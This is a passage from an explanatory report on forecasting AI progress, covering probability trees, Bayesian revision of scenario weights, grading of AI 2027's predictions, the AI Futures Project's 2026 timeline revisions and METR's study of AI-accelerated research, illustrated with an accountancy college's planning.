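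The next question is whether a quarter of small firms will use such an AI by the end of 2030. The college gives this a 50% chance if AI reaches the milestone by 2028 and 10% if it doesn't, since AI could still reach it a year late. The last question is whether junior bookkeeping jobs will fall by a third by 2032.

| Milestone by 2028 | Wide use by 2030 | Chance of this path | Chance that jobs then fall by a third |
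|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 17.5% | 70% |
| Yes | No | 17.5% | 20% |
| No | Yes | 6.5% | 60% |
| No | No | 58.5% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives about a 23% chance that the jobs fall by a third. The chance rises to 45% if AI reaches the milestone and drops to 10.5% if it doesn't, so the milestone is worth watching. Asking whether AI will beat its present score on OSWorld by 2028 would be far less useful, because the answer is almost certainly yes and would hardly change the college's estimate.

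The tree can also help the college decide when to act. At 23%, spending £200,000 now to avoid a £1 million loss has an expected gain of about £26,000. If the college waits until the end of 2028 and redesigns its courses only if AI reaches the milestone, the expected gain is about £88,000, as long as it can still avoid the whole loss. If acting that late would avoid only half the loss, the expected gain from waiting falls to about £9,000, and the college should start now. The choice therefore depends on both the forecast and how long a redesign takes.

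Trees grow quickly, since five yes-or-no questions produce 32 paths. Most of the estimates are never tested. If AI reaches the milestone, nobody will find out whether the college was right about what would have happened if it hadn't. AI may make the estimates cheaper. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI now matches or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional forecasting first among the remaining challenges.

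## Scoring forecasts and revising them

The accountancy college will have to change its estimates long before 2030, because each new model or test result is some evidence about which future is coming. It needs to react enough to avoid preparing for a future that has become unlikely, without redesigning its courses after every headline. AI forecasters had the same problem in 2026, when some moved their dates three times in eight months.

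### How evidence shifts the weights

Suppose the college sorts the possible futures into four classes like the OECD's and gives each a weight. In a 2027 trial, AI keeps the books of most participating firms for three months without help. The college estimates how probable this result would have been in each class, then multiplies each class's old weight by this probability, called the likelihood.

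| AI progress | Old weight | Likelihood of the result | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Slows | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 11% |
| Continues | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 44% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 44% |

The products add up to 0.27, and dividing each by this total gives the new weights:

new weight = (old weight × likelihood) ÷ sum of all the products

The weight on accelerating progress more than doubles, but only to match the weight on continuing progress, which started twice as high. The result was half as likely under continuing progress. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so the new weights would be the same if the result had been ten times less likely in every class. A result can therefore be very surprising without helping the college choose between its scenarios.

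The zero in the first row is risky because anything multiplied by zero is still zero. If the trial turned out to be flawed, multiplying by new likelihoods could not restore the stall's weight. A likelihood of 0.01 would have left the stall with a weight of 0.4%, which later evidence could raise.

The college should write down the likelihoods before it sees the result, because afterwards people who expected rapid progress will tend to feel that it was obvious, and people who expected a stall will find reasons why it doesn't count.

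### Testing the OECD's classes

Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities, but they did project the length of task that AI could complete half the time in mid-2030.

| Class | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | 3 hours |
| Progress Continues | 24 days | Over a month |
| Progress Accelerates | Over a month | Over a month |

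The OECD published the paper in February 2026. The British government's update cites a software horizon of 12 hours for that month, three times what Progress Stalls allows for 2030. The measurement was imprecise, but even the bottom of METR's range, 5.3 hours, was above the scenario's limit. By November, METR's figure was about 40 hours. The OECD counts a day as 24 hours, so the two days in Progress Slows are 48 hours. AI had nearly reached that level three and a half years early.

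Counting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, the OECD's assumptions imply a horizon in November 2026 of about 8.5 hours if progress slows, 10 if it continues and 11 if it accelerates. The measured 40 hours is far above all three, but it does not establish that progress is accelerating in the OECD's sense, because the three classes had hardly separated by then.

Suppose the college again starts from weights of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%, and assumes that measurements are normally distributed around the true class's curve, with a standard deviation of one doubling. The new weights are about 0.3%, 21%, 47% and 31%. The weight on the stall falls almost to zero, but the weight on acceleration rises only from 20% to 31%.

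The weights always add up to 100%, so they can't show that every class fits badly. A forecaster has to check that separately. Here, the college should redraw the OECD's curves before doing more calculations with them.

Nobody publishes an up-to-date time horizon for computer use, but two results described earlier allow a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83.5% of OSWorld's tasks, which typically take a person two minutes, and 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0's, which typically take 1.6 hours. Fitting an S-shaped curve like METR's to those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 15 minutes. The OECD's assumptions imply horizons of about 10, 14 and 19 minutes after a year for the three classes in which progress doesn't stall. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the two tests contain different kinds of work. It is evidence against a stall but barely helps to distinguish among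 the other three classes.

The 40 hours and the OECD's four hours both come from benchmark tasks, so it would be inconsistent to divide only the 40 by the 33-fold gap that Naam found between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's own work. The result, little more than an hour, therefore doesn't make a good case for Progress Stalls. A fairer test of a stall in real work is whether OpenAI's internal horizon is still growing, and it did grow between June and October.

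AI's ability to complete longer software tasks is weak evidence about whether it can learn from a year's work at the joinery. The college should therefore still give some probability to a future in which AI improves at nearly everything except this kind of learning.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 made enough dated predictions for people to check it within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, if the scenario allows six months for a change that takes nine, the pace is 0.67.

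They put the overall pace at about 65%, with a range of 58% to 66% depending on how they combined the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but they trusted that figure less. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data suggested about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

The average covers some very different results:

- **Coding tests** moved slowly. The story had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% at the start.
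- **Revenue** was slightly ahead. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion.
- **OpenAI's valuation** was behind. It reached $500 billion in October 2025, and the story had valuations that high in June.
- **AI's help with research** was behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

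The score for time horizons depends on which prediction is scored. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. The lower score seems fairer, since readers could only use the published curve. Naam judges the forecast more harshly, calculating that the horizons in AI 2027 at 80% success are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

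Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 in AI 2027 to be on pace. For example, companies advertised agents that could book a trip, but few people used them, as the scenario predicted. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips, but Lifland and colleagues think they would probably have heard if that had happened. The largest measured error was in the prediction of how much attention the public would pay to AI.

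Forecasters can convert a pace of progress into a revised date. AI 2027, published in April 2025, has the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence running through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would run from month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

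This method assumes that if events lag behind the scenario, they will keep lagging by the same proportion. AI's speedup of AI research was one of the lagging measures in February 2026, but by November Lifland and colleagues thought it was about five months ahead of the scenario. A single percentage would have hidden this change. The forecasters graded their own work, but they published every prediction and its result in a spreadsheet, so others can check the grades.

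### Whose forecasts came closest

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that their "six months" was better read as six to 18 months.

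| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI reached it in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |

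AI advanced in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

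A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. Todd's 7% scores 0.93², or about 0.86, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But one event isn't enough to show that a forecaster is bad, because events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14. A fair score requires many questions that don't all depend on the same surprise.

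Todd's comparison doesn't meet that standard. The answers to most of his questions depend on whether AI progress was fast, so a group that always expects fast progress would have done well even if it knew nothing. The company leaders' record is mainly evidence that progress was fast. It would be better evidence of forecasting skill if they had also correctly predicted a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues add that people who are good at forecasting short-term, precise questions may be poor at long-term, vague ones, such as when AI will match human abilities in general. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analyzed 95 past predictions about AI and could not tell the experts' forecasts from other people's.

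Todd's explanation of his errors is more useful to the college than the ranking. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores 4% may be much closer to being solved than it looks.

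Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. A college that relied on the slow forecasts would have badly underestimated what AI could do, but its estimate of how many bookkeepers had jobs would have been roughly right.

### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project is a good case for studying revision because it publishes changes to its forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. The forecasters then revised their dates in April, August and November.

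Two milestones are easy to confuse here. The Automated Coder (AC) is about coding alone, while the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also requires excellent research judgement and comes later in the model. These are the medians:

| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
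| August | SAR | About the end of 2028 | – | – |
| November | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In November, Kokotajlo expected SAR in the same year for which he had forecast AC, an earlier milestone, in August. Comparing only the dates could make his forecast look almost unchanged. Lifland's forecast moved much further. In August, he gave an even chance that AC would arrive in 2030 or later, and in November he expected SAR in 2027.

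The main reason for the April revision was METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project reports that new models had stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They also gave a little weight to continued predictions from researchers at AI companies that automated research would come soon.

The August revision added the measures based on coding uplift and revenue. Kokotajlo also moved his date one month earlier because AC would arrive in mid-2027 if events moved at 75% of the pace in AI 2027. The ranges stayed very wide. Lifland and colleagues give Kokotajlo's 80% range as January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's as June 2027 to October 2070.

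From August, their forecasts explicitly assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Earlier forecasts were vague about this, so part of any change since April may come from the clarified assumption rather than new evidence. If companies agree to slow down in 2027 and SAR arrives in 2030, that won't test the forecasts, because they assumed no such slowdown.

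### Keeping only the paths that fit

METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the November revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR's two main figures give about the same result, since progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

They then used this figure to filter their existing model:

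1. The model simulates many paths, each with different values for the uncertain quantities, such as how fast AI's research taste improves.
2. For each path, the forecasters look up how much AI is speeding up progress in November 2026.
3. They keep the paths that match 1.7 and discard the rest.
4. The dates in the remaining paths become the new forecast.

This is the same calculation the college used, but with thousands of small scenarios instead of four large ones. Each path gets a likelihood of one if it matches the evidence and zero if it doesn't.

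The filtered model gave a median of February 2027 for SAR. When the forecasters also required AI to have sped up progress 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. Paths that match only the November figure tend to be ones in which the speed-up is growing very fast, and the May figure removes some of those. Simpler methods gave later dates:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
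| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement on roughly 2027 is less impressive than it looks, since several of these methods rely on data from the same company.

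The forecasters had not expected this. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. A mistake in the model is a more natural explanation than chance.

Lifland and colleagues consider possible errors in the model's input values and in its structure, but reach no firm conclusion. The first possible error they list concerns coding by AI that is already close to the AC level. The filtering suggests that the model may also have underestimated AI's research taste, because in the typical surviving path AI matched the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The forecasters now appear to have overcorrected in December 2025 as well, when they decided to assume less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

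The miss also makes the filtered forecast less reliable. The paths that survive filtering are extreme ones from a model that seems to be wrong somewhere, and they share its other errors. Filtering also treats 1.7 as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

A softer filter can give a very different answer. Suppose AI speeds up progress 1.2 times in 80% of the simulated paths, 1.4 times in 16% and 1.7 times in 4%. A strict filter keeps only the fastest group. A softer one keeps all three and weights each by how likely METR's result would be in that group. Suppose the result would be 0.4 times as likely in the middle group as in the fastest, and 0.1 times as likely in the slowest. The fastest group's weight then rises from 4% to 22%, and the slowest group still has 43%. Lifland and colleagues considered several other kinds of evidence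 rather than simply adopting the filtered date, but the example shows why a surprising measurement should rarely replace everything a forecaster believed before.

Tadepalli (2026) raises a different objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, one that can do all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines usually accept that this speedup may happen, but doubt that the resulting AI would master other work quickly, because companies would first have to collect data from other fields. People with short and long timelines both predict an acceleration at Anthropic, so observing one shouldn't favor either view.

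This seems right, and it matters for how the parts of a scenario fit together. METR's study is a good reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but a weaker reason to expect AI that can decide whether a roof was repaired or improved.

### Reassessment triggers

Planners can't rerun a model every week, so Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners name in advance some observable events that would lead them to revise their assumptions. Their two examples are AI that can complete software projects of several weeks without help and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Either would mean revising plans that assume a long timeline.

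Whether AI has met the first trigger depends on how the trigger is read. METR's 50% horizon is about one working week. At the latest doubling time, it would reach two weeks around March 2027, but the 80% horizon probably wouldn't until about the end of that year. If a single success is enough, AI has arguably met the trigger already, since it formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which would surely take people many weeks. If the trigger requires dependable work inside a company, Naam's figures suggest that AI is far from meeting it.

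The second trigger is harder to judge because nobody has agreed how to count research. The eightfold rise in merged code suggests that AI does more than half of the coding at Anthropic, but METR found that AI could not yet contribute nearly as much on its own to the most important parts of training. METR's 80% figure doesn't settle the question either, because it measures AI's share of the acceleration rather than its share of the research. On a reasonable reading, AI has met the trigger for coding but not for research as a whole.

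Even the more precise trigger in Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling of the pace of progress, is open to dispute. Cotra thinks the company has already met this trigger, but notes that Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of using such events to trigger a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations and many other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change much after any one of them. They recommend tracking several kinds of evidence instead, including novel reasoning, the automation of research, economic effects, computing investment and capabilities that threaten security. Their summary of this evidence soon needed updating, because in early 2026 they described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, and by September AI was scoring 94%.

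This caution still allows for triggers, as long as a trigger only requires people to review their forecast. The college could decide that if AI closes the monthly accounts of 20 local firms for six months in a row, the governors will redo their probability tree within a month. They would not have to decide beforehand how to respond to the result.

Different decisions also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues think that security measures should respond to what AI can do in a test, because a dangerous ability matters before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, but governments have to build the means of providing it years earlier. Similarly, the college can wait for evidence before it drops a course, but it needs to start writing the replacement sooner.

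Both of RAND's examples would shorten a planner's timeline rather than lengthen it. A planner who watches only for signs of faster progress will eventually find some. The college could also plan to reconsider if METR's time horizon fails to double in a year, or if local firms try AI bookkeepers and go back to human ones.

### Many revisions from one report

METR's study changed many minds within two weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the reactions. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

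When several experts shorten their timelines in the same month, mostly in response to the same report, a planner may mistake each change for new evidence. In the college's first example, counting the report twice would raise the weight on accelerating progress from 44% to 65% without any new information. The college should ask what each expert knew that the others didn't.

Outsiders also have to decide how much to trust a report whose evidence they can't see. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the public version leaves out METR's specific evidence that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

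The November forecast depends heavily on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. If AI caused 40% of the extra progress instead of 80%, it would have sped up progress about 1.4 times rather than 1.7, and the filter would have kept a different and probably slower set of paths. To explain the rest of the acceleration, Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out, and nostalgebraist suspects a one-time gain from reinforcement learning.

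Forecasters can allow for hidden evidence by revising their weights only part of the way. If the college thinks there is a 50% chance that a result is sound and a 50% chance that it contains no information, it should move halfway from its old weights to the new ones. In the first example, the weight on accelerating progress would rise from 20% to 32% instead of 44%, and the stall would keep 5%. If METR or Anthropic later published the missing evidence, the college could adopt the new weights in full or return to the old ones.

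Reacting too little is also a mistake, and Todd's comparison suggests it was the more common one. The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all shortened its timelines. A forecaster who expects the next piece of evidence to shorten her timeline should shorten it now, so a long run of changes in one direction is a sign she has been updating too slowly. Three revisions are too few to be sure of this, especially since the one before them lengthened the timelines.

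Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 could attract money that speeds up the technology's development, or alarm governments into delaying it. Anyone who scores the forecast in 2028 will have to consider what people did because they believed it.
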